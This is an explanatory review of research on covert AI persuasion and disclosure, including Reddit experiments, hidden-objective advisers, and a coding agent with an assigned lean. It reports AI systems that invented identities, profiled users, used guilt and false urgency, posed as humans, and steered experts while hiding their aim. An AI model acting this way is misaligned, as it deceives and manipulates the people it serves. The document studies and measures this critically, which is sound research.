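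Some techniques leave no trace in the text. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot adapted to signals from participants' bodies. The 24 participants each had four conversations, two before the researchers disclosed the sensing and two after. Before the disclosure, participants rated conversations with sensing 3.75 for persuasiveness on average, and those without it 2.33. Afterwards the gap shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, which is small enough to be chance. Tests for such techniques have to ask people what information they think the chatbot had. The experiment is weak evidence about the effect of disclosure, because the disclosed conversations always came later, when people may have been tired or used to the chatbot. The ratings also measure only how persuasive the chatbot seemed.

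People's own reports are a poor guide to what influenced them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced the agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and attributed their valuations to the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

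To measure this gap, researchers need to measure the actual effect and the reported effect on the same scale. In a hypothetical example, people rate a policy 12 points higher after talking to a persuasive AI and 2 points higher after a balanced conversation, so the actual effect is 10 points. When asked how far the conversation moved them, the persuasion group says 4 points on average and the other group says 1. The reported effect is therefore 3 points, which leaves 7 of the 10 points unreported.

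This calculation works only for group averages. It can't identify who was unaware of being influenced, because nobody can observe what a particular person would have thought without the conversation. It also can't separate people who didn't notice the influence from people who noticed and would rather not say so, and the estate agents could have been in either group.

### Why false alarms matter

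If 45% of people say a chatbot was trying to steer them, it is tempting to conclude that 45% detected the attempt. But some people say this about any chatbot, especially when a researcher has just raised the idea. The only way to find out how many is to put the same question to people whose chatbot was not steering them. These figures are invented:

| | Chatbot with a hidden aim | Chatbot with no aim | Difference |
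|---|---|---|---|
| Test A: "It was steering me" | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| Test B: "It was steering me" | 45% | 40% | 5 points |

People in Test B could barely tell the chatbot with a hidden aim from the innocent one. The hidden aim looks easier to detect in that test because people were suspicious in general, and they suspected the innocent chatbot almost as often as the other one.

Subtraction gives a good first estimate. A slightly better one allows for people who failed to notice the aim but would have said "yes" anyway. If these people raise false alarms at the same rate as the comparison group, then

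share who detected the aim = (hits − false alarms) / (1 − false alarms)

where "hits" is the share who correctly report steering. For Test A this gives (0.30 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 26%. For Test B it gives (0.45 − 0.40) / 0.60, or about 8%.

When a study measures whether people detect covert influence, the comparison group should discuss the same subject as the other groups. The usual comparison, a neutral chat about something unrelated such as cats, is less suitable for measuring detection than for measuring a change of opinion, because it gives people little reason to suspect a political or commercial motive. The false-alarm rate would be too low, and people would look more perceptive than they are. For a chatbot that secretly favours one fund, a balanced conversation about savings is a better comparison.

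### Hidden speakers with invented lives

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum on which OpenAI based its ChangeMyView test. The people the accounts argued with didn't know they were talking to AI or taking part in an experiment. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes a system that wrote 16 possible replies to a post, used an AI judge to pick one in a tournament, and posted it after a random delay. For some replies, other models first inferred the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history.

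Forum users could not have inferred the tournament or the profiling from a comment, so the experiment hid the speaker, the purpose and much of the technique. The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators made it public on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and the principal investigator received a formal warning.

Reddit later allowed the moderators to release the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of them from 33 accounts. In 657 comments (42.9%), the AI adopted an identity to give itself authority, claiming a background, profession or experience, such as being a lawyer, an immigrant or a veteran. In 707 comments (46.1%), it referred to people's identities, such as their age, religion or politics, to align with someone or challenge their view. At least one of the two appeared in 1,030 comments (67.2%),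 so 334 must have contained both.

A language model has never practised law or served in an army, so each adopted identity was false, and these comments score on deceptiveness as well as covertness. The other 57.1% are harder to classify. They concealed the model mostly by not disclosing it, but forum users normally expect to be arguing with people, so an ordinary-looking account may mislead them without stating anything false about itself.

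The 42.9% figure probably understates how much the AI made up about itself. Jaidka and Ahmed also found appeals to personal experience in 991 comments (64.7%). In one, the AI said it had met construction workers who could explain social issues better than political analysts. Such an experience is invented even if the speaker never claims to belong to a particular group. Claims to formal credentials were much rarer, at 3.9%.

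The comments don't establish whether the false biographies made them more persuasive. Users can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, and according to public reports, each account received between 6 and 12. But there were no openly AI accounts for comparison, and the released data don't show which model wrote a comment or whether it had used personal information. To measure the effect of a false biography, a sensible follow-up with consenting participants would give some people an AI that says nothing about itself and others an AI that makes the same arguments with a false biography.

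### An honest adviser with a secret lean

An AI can hide its aim without lying. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the common assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. The full paper, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tests this with 50 analysts experienced in working out cause and effect from data.

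The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about an hour on a task for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate the effect of a paid advisory programme on member farms, then recommend whether to expand or end it. They faced four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options, such as whether to count every farm equally or give larger farms more weight.

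A coin toss determined which option the agent would favour in each of these decisions and in the final recommendation. The researchers put this preference in hidden instructions. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the instructions also told the agent to stay honest, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so the analysts' own preferences would have matched it about 50% of the time, which is the baseline for comparison. The paper also reports the result as an effect of 72 percentage points, the difference between how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it (about 86%) and when the agent favoured the other one (about 14%).

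The 72 points can be read as the percentage of analytical decisions settled by the coin toss, assuming that in each decision the analyst either followed the coin or stuck to a preference unrelated to it. If 72% of decisions followed the coin, the other 28% would match it by chance half the time, adding 14 points for a total of 86% agreement.

When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated points the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. 52% felt that the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, adds that six participants guessed that the study was about AI's influence on people, but none suspected that a coin toss had decided the agent's opinions. Asking participants whether they were suspicious in general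 therefore can't replace asking them about the agent's aim.

The 15% is weaker evidence of unawareness than it looks, because people asked to justify a statistical method usually talk about the method, just as they explain a fact without naming the teacher they learned it from. Some analysts may have known where their reasons came from. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. The 77% also needs a baseline, because some analysts would have thought of the same reasons on their own. A direct question, such as "Would you have chosen this without the agent?", would better match the actual effect.

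The agent made a good case for one option and rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. In 77% of the decisions (a separate figure from the 77% of people who repeated its points), it gave its view before the analyst had taken a side. In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When the agent disagreed with a side the analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60% of the time.

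The trial is best described as high on covertness and low, but not zero, on deceptiveness. The agent could make its one-sided case without writing anything false, and each option was defensible, so nobody ended up with a wrong answer. The omissions could still mislead, because an analyst who hears only the arguments for weighting farms equally may wrongly come to believe that the choice is obvious.

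Its effect on the final recommendation is less certain. The lean assigned by coin toss for that decision had an estimated effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, however, the coin tosses predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An adviser may therefore be able to influence the conclusion through the smaller choices, without arguing for it directly.

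The trial also used only one task, with synthetic data. The participants knew the statistics but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. Experts working in their own field might well be harder to influence. The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 people had already started. On the other hand, an agent may have a lean that nobody assigned. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Ordinary users of such an agent could be following a consistent preference that they don't know about and its developer never chose.

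### Hidden objectives, with and without tactics

Both options in the analyst trial were reasonable. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied advisers that secretly worked against the user. The 233 participants considered either financial decisions, such as purchases, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included products that did not exist, cost too much or made the buyer dependent on them. The harmful responses to emotional problems included self-blame.

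Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three AI advisers. The neutral adviser tried to help the user. The second had a hidden objective to steer the user to a harmful option. The third had the same kind of objective plus a set of established psychological tactics, including charm, guilt and false urgency.

| Outcome | Neutral | Hidden objective | Hidden objective plus tactics |
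|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Finance: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Finance: mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Finance: found the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
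| Emotional: mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Emotional: found the adviser helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different percentages for two of the financial results, 62.3% for the hidden objective and 35.8% for the neutral adviser. The table uses the figures from the main results, which match the effect sizes reported there.

Adding the tactics did not make people choose harmful options more often. It changed how strongly they felt about the options, but not in a consistent direction. Compared with the neutral group, the hidden objective alone raised ratings of the harmful financial option by 0.48 standard deviations, and the version with tactics raised them by 0.68. In emotional decisions, the hidden objective alone raised ratings of the harmful option by 0.56, and the version with tactics raised them by 0.34. Akbulut and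 colleagues also found no clear gain from added tactics in their policy conversations.

The tactics may also have made people more likely to suspect the adviser. In financial decisions, 28.9% of people whose adviser used them mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose adviser had only the hidden objective. With about 39 people in each group, that is roughly eleven people compared with five, so the difference could be chance. The contrast with the neutral adviser, which nobody suspected, is more convincing. In emotional decisions, the three groups did not differ significantly.

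These rates have a false-alarm baseline because the neutral adviser discussed the same decisions. But Sabour and colleagues did not ask whether the adviser had an ulterior motive. They counted only people who raised the subject themselves, and others may have noticed something without mentioning it. A direct question would probably have produced more detections and more false alarms. The researchers also take the helpfulness ratings as a sign that people were largely unaware, but those ratings don't settle the matter, since a person can find a salesman helpful and still know what he wants.

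Sabour and colleagues conclude that hidden objectives are enough to cause harm. The experiment supports this for a harmful objective combined with concealment, but it doesn't show that the concealment caused the harm. The two advisers differed in their objectives as well as in what they hid. The neutral one helped people find the best option, while the other steered them away from it. People who follow bad advice will do worse whether or not its motive is hidden. To measure the effect of concealment, the researchers would have needed an adviser that pushed the harmful option and disclosed that objective.

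The tactics group has a similar problem. The list mixed pressure with deceit, and the adviser used the tactics at very different rates. In financial conversations, 29.8% of its replies tried to make the user feel good and 23.1% used diversion, but only 3.0% used urgency and 3.9% fabricated information. The comparison therefore gives some evidence about the mix of tactics the adviser used, but little about urgency or fabrication in particular.

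### Eight weeks of stealth and one open argument

The analysts and the advice-seekers were both paying attention to a decision that the AI was meant to influence, but most of the time people use chatbots for other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that had to wait until an opportunity for persuasion arose.

The field experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that stealthily argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, and then had one overtly persuasive conversation.

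Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. The stealth result could be due to chance. If the three groups were about the same size, chance alone would typically produce a difference of around 0.04 standard deviations between any two of them, before any adjustment for people's starting views.

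It would be easy to read this as proof that open persuasion works better than hidden persuasion. But the stealth chatbot and the overt conversation differed in much more than openness:

- The overt conversation was about the policy from start to finish. The stealth chatbot could argue only if the user brought up the topic.
- A declared argument can present its whole case in order. A chatbot that has to stay inconspicuous must fit a point or two into an answer about something else.
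- The overt conversation came after the eight weeks of ordinary use, so its arguments were probably fresher when people gave their final opinions. Some of the stealth arguments could have been weeks old. Attitude changes fade, as Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found when they went back to their participants months later.

How often the topic arose matters most. Suppose it came up for only one person in ten. An average effect of 0.034 could then mean that nine people did not change and the tenth moved by 0.34, almost as much as someone in the overt conversation. If the topic came up every week for everybody, the same average would mean that stealthy arguments hardly work. The average alone can't distinguish these cases, but counting the persuasive messages each person received would help. The analysis should also compare people who raised the topic with people in the unmodified group who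 raised it too, because people who ask about economic policy probably differ from those who don't.

The word "overt" is also ambiguous. Kalla uses it for the kind of conversation set up in most earlier survey experiments, including the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the AI was not allowed to reveal its aim. Such a conversation is overt in that the AI visibly argues for one side, but covert in that nobody has told the listener the AI's aim. Telling people the aim doesn't necessarily make the AI much less persuasive. When Costello and colleagues warned people that an AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory, they detected no reduction in its effect.

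Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through a political argument. This is a good point about exposure whatever the reason for the small stealth effect, since a persuader who rarely gets to argue will have little influence, however good the arguments are. It is less reassuring about people who ask a chatbot for political advice. They start the conversation themselves, so a chatbot with a hidden lean could argue at length and directly, much as Claude did with the analysts. The experiment also tested the harder task of moving people away from a view they already held. The analysts often had no view when the agent gave its own, and a user with no opinion on a local planning vote may be in the same position.

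## What disclosure experiments show about hidden aims

Kalla's stealth chatbot and overt conversation differed both in what people knew and in how much the AI could argue. A disclosure experiment removes the second difference. Everyone talks to the same chatbot with the same instructions, and the researchers tell a randomly chosen group what it is trying to achieve. If that group changes its mind less than the rest, the disclosure is the reason.

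The effect of hiding the aim is then a subtraction:

concealment premium = effect with the aim undisclosed − effect with the aim disclosed

The extra influence a persuader gains by hiding its aim can be called a "concealment premium", though the term isn't established. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chatbot selling the Harbour Fund raises the fund's share of users' savings by ten percentage points when it hides its commission, and by seven when a notice reveals it. The premium is then three percentage points. It would be zero if users didn't care about the commission or had all guessed it anyway.

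Changing the chatbot instead of the notice can give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of concealment. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 55.5% of the people who saw the warning and labels chose a sponsored book, compared with 40.7% of those whose chatbot was told to conceal its persuasion. The two groups differed in intensity as well as covertness, because the chatbot hid its promotion partly by doing less of it. It spent 29 more words on a sponsored book than on the others, compared with 64 more in the labelled group. The 14.8-point difference therefore doesn't isolate the effect of concealment.

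### What people do when they recognise persuasion

The theory behind most disclosure research comes from Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*. They argued that earlier theories had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics. Applied to a chatbot, their model works roughly like this:

1. People build up beliefs about persuasion from experience. These cover what persuaders want, which tactics they use, how the tactics work on the mind, and which ones are fair.
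2. Something in a conversation suggests that the speaker is trying to persuade. It could be a label, an odd compliment, or the fact that every argument points the same way.
3. The speaker's words take on a different meaning. "This fund has low fees" sounded like information, and now it sounds like part of a sales pitch.
4. The person responds in a way that suits their own goals. One user stops reading, another looks for flaws, and a third, who needs a fund anyway, checks the fees and carries on.
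5. The person revises their opinion of the product and of the seller, and remembers the experience next time.

A disclosure affects the second step, so it should have little effect on people who have already worked out the aim. The model also doesn't imply that people who recognise persuasion will reject it. Someone can know a friend is trying to talk them into a holiday and be glad of it.

Recognizing a hidden motive also takes effort. Campbell and Kirmani (2000) found that people with other things on their minds were less likely to suspect a salesperson's motive unless it was obvious. The analysts who worked with Anthropic's coding agent were in a similar position, because they were solving a statistical problem while the agent recommended one solution.

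### Warnings before a speech

Psychologists tested disclosure decades before chatbots existed. In a typical experiment, they warned some people that a message would argue against their view, then compared them with people who got the same message without a warning. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined 17 such studies. On average, warned people ended up 0.42 standard deviations further from the message's position than unwarned people, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.63.

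Two experiments that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published in 1977 suggest why. Participants learned the topic and position of a message, then spent a few minutes writing down their thoughts before receiving it. The warning reduced agreement by about 0.75 standard deviations in both experiments, though the samples were small (120 and 45 people). Wood and Quinn left such studies out of their average because the writing task encourages people to think up objections.

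Other studies in the same review support this explanation. In three experiments, some participants had to do an unrelated task, such as arithmetic, between the warning and the message. The warning produced resistance of 0.69 to 1.57 standard deviations in people who weren't distracted, but none in distracted people, who agreed with the message slightly more than unwarned people did. A notice that appears while someone is busy may therefore produce little resistance even if they read it.

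Warnings also work better on subjects that matter to people. In *Effects of Forewarning of Persuasive Intent and Involvement on Cognitive Responses* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1979), students warned of an attempt to persuade them thought of more counterarguments and fewer favourable points. Wood and Quinn calculate that the warning reduced agreement by 1.32 standard deviations among students whom the subject concerned directly and by 0.17 among the others. A concealment premium measured on obscure policies may therefore be too low for a decision about someone's own savings.

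The timing of the opinion question can reverse the result. When researchers asked for opinions after the warning but before the message, people moved towards the position they expected to hear, by 0.43 standard deviations on average. The shift was largest when they expected the message to come from an expert. Wood and Quinn think people agree in advance so that they don't feel gullible later. An AI experiment should therefore take the first rating before any disclosure and the last one after the conversation.

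### Sponsorship labels

Advertising researchers have tested disclosure with labels such as "Sponsored". In a 2017 study of Facebook posts, Boerman, Willemsen and van der Aa found that a label made people more aware of advertising when a celebrity had shared the post, but not when a brand had. People already expect a brand to be selling something. A 2020 meta-analysis by Eisend, Boerman and others found that disclosing sponsored content generally made people more likely to recognise it as advertising and less favourable towards the brand.

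A label can't inform people who miss it. If it has no effect on them, then

average effect of a label = share who notice it × effect on those who notice

If only 40% of people notice a disclosure label and it lowers persuasion by ten points among them, the average fall is four points. A small average fall can therefore mean that few people noticed the label, or that many noticed it but it had little effect on them. Researchers need to ask participants what they saw to tell which happened.

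According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google put adverts in its AI-written search summaries on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. There is still little research on how labelling such adverts affects readers. *LLMAdBench* (2026) compares the same advert with and without a "Sponsored" label, keeping the question and the chatbot's answer the same. It collects people's preferences about where an advert should appear, which is useful for designers but doesn't measure whether the label changes what people buy.

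Salvi and colleagues measured the choices of 2,012 American e-book readers, using a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people picked one. When the chatbot actively promoted them without disclosure, that share rose by 34.4 percentage points. Disclosure through a warning and labels reduced the increase by 5.7 points, or about a sixth.

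That fall was not statistically significant, but the disclosure may still have had an effect. The published standard errors give a 95% confidence interval for the change from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1. A fall of 12.5 points would be more than a third of the effect of promotion. The comparison is also less reliable because the two groups took part in separate studies, about two weeks apart.

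The researchers then asked whether people had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the chatbot had favoured. Accuracy averaged 35.1% in the labelled group, 17.9% when the chatbot promoted books openly but without labels, and 9.5% when it had instructions to hide what it was doing. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero, so the 35.1% doesn't prove that most people missed the labels. Some may have seen them and felt that a labelled promotion wasn't biased.

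Labels may also inform people less than a full explanation does. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1. The researchers then explained the whole experiment and let them choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in all three groups whose chatbot had promoted books, including the one that had seen warnings and labels. If the labels had already given people all the relevant information, the explanation should have changed fewer minds in that group. But the researchers also framed the study as research on manipulation, which may have put people off for other reasons.

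### Does it matter that the speaker is an AI?

Most proposals for AI disclosure concern the speaker's identity. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of early experiments, describes mixed results. In one experiment, people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. In another, a label made little difference when messages were tailored to the reader's personality. Some of these experiments measured how persuasive a message seemed, but people can call a message unconvincing and still change their minds.

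Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They asked 1,601 Americans for their views on one of four policies before and after reading a message written by GPT-4o. Everyone reading about a given policy saw the same message. It came with a label naming an expert AI model as the author, a label naming a human policy expert, or no label.

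On average, the messages moved people by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), so it probably removed no more than about two of the ten points. Older people, however, moved about three points less when they thought an AI had written the message than when they thought a human expert had.

This result is informative because many people learned something new from the label. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, while about 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. However, the word "expert" on the label may have offset any doubts about machines. The messages also relied on evidence and expert opinion, and a fact may be just as convincing from a machine as from a person, though a story about the author's childhood probably wouldn't be.

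*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for conversations. An AI argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about ten points on average, with no significant difference between the two groups.

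The deception only partly worked. In their comments afterwards, 45% of the "expert" group clearly described a human and 21% suspected an AI. The rest didn't write enough to tell. Excluding people who suspected an AI didn't change the result, but those people may have differed from the others in ways that also affected how easily they changed their minds.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They recruited people with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines, and each person debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. To make the AI pass as human, the researchers invented backstories, added spelling mistakes and delays, and ran the study only during office hours. Compared with a chat about the fire service, debating a partner they knew was an AI reduced people's confidence in the theory by 7.9 points,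 while debating the supposed human reduced it by 13.8. The difference of 5.9 points had a confidence interval from 2.6 to 9.2.

The measured gap may be too large, because the researchers removed 87 people from the human group who doubted that their partner was human, but didn't screen the AI group in the same way. That left about 182 people in the human group. If the 87 had changed their minds only as much as the AI group did, including them would shrink the gap to about four points. If they hadn't changed their minds at all, it would shrink to about 1.4 points.

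Still, identity could well matter more in a debate about vaccines than in one about student athletes' pay. People who thought their partner was human rated them as more neutral, and this rating statistically explained much of the gap. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have grown warier of chatbots since Boissin and colleagues' study, especially on health. Their comparison is also between a false human identity and an honest AI label, so it combines the effect of lying with the effect of hiding that the speaker is an AI.

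### An experiment that disclosed the aim

None of these identity labels told people what the AI was trying to achieve. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested both kinds of disclosure in one experiment. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot from "a campaign promoting this policy". The chatbot used Hackenburg and colleagues' information prompt, which included an instruction to hide the goal.

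One group saw nothing before the chat. Another saw a card identifying their partner as an AI, then a banner throughout the conversation. The last group saw the same AI label with the added text "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." Their card also gave the position the chatbot would argue for, stated that the chatbot had been instructed not to reveal its goal, and quoted the instructions. People had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds. The chatbot had no information about what anyone had seen, so it could not adjust its approach.

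| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label, aim and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average support before the chat (0–100) | 51.3 | 49.6 | 49.3 |
| Average change in support (points) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Said afterwards that their partner was an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed during the chat, by a search for set phrases | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The AI label made almost no difference because nearly everyone in the first group, which saw no label, already knew they were talking to an AI. 29.5% of that group even falsely remembered seeing one. The label was easy to notice, since 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it.

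A nonsignificant result can come from a study too small to detect an effect, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also ran an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided to treat any effect of the label smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as practically zero. After adjusting for people's earlier support, they estimated an effect of 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The whole interval lies within their limits, which is good evidence that the label had little effect in this setting. This result doesn't show what a label would do where people can't otherwise tell that they are dealing with an AI, such as under a social media post.

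### Calculating the concealment premium

The last two groups both saw the AI label, but only one learned the aim, so comparing them gives the best estimate of the premium. Their average changes in the table differ by 13.1 − 6.3 = 6.8 points. After adjusting for people's starting support, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate 6.83 points.

Adjustment matters more when the comparison is with the group that saw no disclosure. The raw gap is 12.6 − 6.3 = 6.3 points, but the adjusted gap is 6.77, because the undisclosed group began two points higher and people who start lower have more room to rise. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra point of starting support went with 0.3 points less change. Given only the difference in starting support, the group that learned the aim should have risen about 0.6 points more than the other, so the raw gap understates the disclosure's effect.

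The confidence interval comes from the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary if the experiment were repeated with new participants:

6.83 ± 1.96 × 1.24 = 4.4 to 9.3 points

If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true premium. This interval is so far from zero that chance is a poor explanation for the result. But the interval accounts only for chance differences between samples of people, not for how much the premium would change with another chatbot, another set of issues or a differently worded card.

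Dividing 6.8 by 13.1 suggests that hiding the aim accounted for about 52% of the change in opinion. Replacing 6.8 with 4.4 or 9.3 gives a share of about a third or about 70%. The share is less certain than the premium in points because the experiment had no group that chatted about something neutral. If any conversation would have raised people's answers by two points, the chatbot's real effect in the AI-label group would be 11.1 points and the share would be 61%. The premium in points would stay the same, because this hypothetical rise would affect both groups equally.

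The premium also didn't depend on a few unusual policies. Compared with no disclosure, disclosing the aim reduced persuasion by 7.6 points in the more persuadable half of the study's 60 issues and by 6.2 points in the other half. It is unknown whether the premium is as large on issues where people hardly change their views, although it could not be six points if the whole effect were only three.

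Afterwards, 79.1% of those who had seen the disclosure of the aim recalled it correctly, and 1.4% of the AI-label group wrongly thought they had seen one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the difference between these rates, 77.7 percentage points, to estimate the effect on people who took the message in. Dividing the overall effect (6.66 points in this analysis) by 0.777 gives 8.6 points. This assumes that the disclosure had no effect on anyone who later forgot it, which seems doubtful because someone could become wary while reading it and then forget what it said.

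People's responses in the chat fit the persuasion knowledge model. Those who knew the aim were more aware of the persuasion attempt and argued against it more in their heads. They also rated the chatbot as colder and the conversation as more manipulative. This looks more like scrutiny than the angry resistance that reactance theory describes, because they weren't significantly angrier. They also sent slightly more messages than the group with no disclosure (3.4 compared with 3.0), so they didn't simply give up.

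### What else the disclosure may have changed

The disclosure revealed the aim, the method and the order to conceal the aim all at once. Any of these could have produced most of the 6.8 points. The order to conceal may have been particularly damaging, because people learned that the chatbot had instructions to keep something from them. A chatbot that opened with "I'd like to change your mind about rail fares" would have no such secret, so it might lose less of its effect.

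Participants also had to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot before they could continue. In real life, some people who learned the aim would close the window. Suppose 30% left without reading anything and the rest moved by 6.3 points. The average change would be 0.7 × 6.3 = 4.4 points. Hiding an aim could therefore increase persuasion more outside an experiment, because it also keeps people in the conversation.

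The effect of correcting people's ignorance is harder to separate from the effect of creating distrust. A stern warning in a red box might make people doubt even a perfectly balanced chatbot. If so, part of the premium comes from the warning itself and doesn't measure how much people were fooled without it.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) shows that warning people about a chatbot's political bias can make it less persuasive. The participants were 2,144 Americans who held what most academic economists consider a misconception, such as that rent control is beneficial. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to persuade them of the economists' view while staying truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources hostile to their own political party. The strongest version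 of this warning reduced the change in their beliefs by 28% (95% confidence interval 16 to 40%).

The warning contained no information about what ChatGPT would argue or why. It gave people a reason to distrust an AI that was trying to correct them, and they responded by arguing more. A milder message about bias in general, which didn't mention the other party, had less effect than either partisan warning. So a fall in persuasion after a warning doesn't by itself show that people had been missing something they needed to know.

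A more neutral warning can still have a large effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that language models may make honest mistakes, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. The two experiments included 3,208 Americans. Participants in one discussed housing with GPT-4.1, and those in the other discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. In the combined results, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37 to 60%).

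This is close to the halving that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found, but the reductions in points were smaller because the chatbots had moved people less to begin with. The warning reduced the effect by 1.8 points in the housing experiment and 3.2 in the other, although the second result narrowly missed significance. Reports of a concealment premium should include both the percentage and point reductions.

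In the second experiment, another group saw the general warning and also learned which side the AI would argue for. The reduction was 3.5 points, almost the same as the 3.2 points for the general warning alone. Perhaps people don't need to know the direction in advance, because it becomes obvious once the AI starts arguing and the general warning has already told them what to look for. Or both warnings may work by making people suspicious of AI, whatever it says. Naming the direction could still have a moderate benefit, since the confidence interval for each reduction is nearly seven points wide.

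Some evidence suggests that the warnings do not make people much more suspicious of AI in general. Orchinik and Rand measured trust in AI before and after the conversation and found that the warnings had no significant effect on it (a change of −0.8 points out of 100, with an interval from −2.4 to +0.7). In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the partisan warning slightly lowered trust in AI chatbots. But people can keep their general trust in AI and still become suspicious of the particular chatbot they are using, so a better test would ask about that chatbot and also put the same warning before a balanced conversation.

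Warnings don't always work. The one in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy study had no detectable effect. Orchinik and Rand point out that they tested political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and that factual beliefs may respond differently. Someone who learns that a chatbot is campaigning for a rail policy has good reason to wonder what the other side would say, but a person who believes the moon landings were faked still has to deal with the evidence against that belief, even after learning that the chatbot wants to change their mind.

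## Deceptiveness: false claims, misleading truths and omissions

Disclosing that a chatbot earns a commission on the Harbour Fund makes its persuasion less covert, but users still have to rely on it for facts about the fund, and its claims may be false. Checking whether each sentence is true is not enough to measure deceptiveness, because a chatbot can make an honest mistake or mislead users with true statements.

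### Errors, lies and misleading truths

The fund lost money in two of the last ten years. Suppose the chatbot writes that it lost money in only one. This is an error if the chatbot misread a table, and a lie if it had the right figure but gave the wrong one to make the sale. A transcript alone may not show which it is, because the sentence is the same in both cases.

The scoring rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) do not count ordinary mistakes, openly harmful advice or clearly labelled fiction as deceptive. They also exclude confident argument for a position, unless it includes fabrication or deliberately misleading framing. Persuasion tests need this last exclusion because a model told to persuade will argue for one side, and a judge that counted all one-sided argument as deceptive would give every such model a high score.

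Unfounded confidence is harder to classify. In an example from *The Polite Liar* (2025), a chatbot with no access to shipping data tells a customer that, based on typical shipping times, a parcel should arrive within three to five business days. The estimate doesn't contradict any information the chatbot has, and it may be right, but the customer may think the chatbot has looked the parcel up. The answer is milder than a lie because the chatbot mentions what the estimate is based on. The essay attributes such confidence to training in which human raters prefer confident answers to "I don't know".

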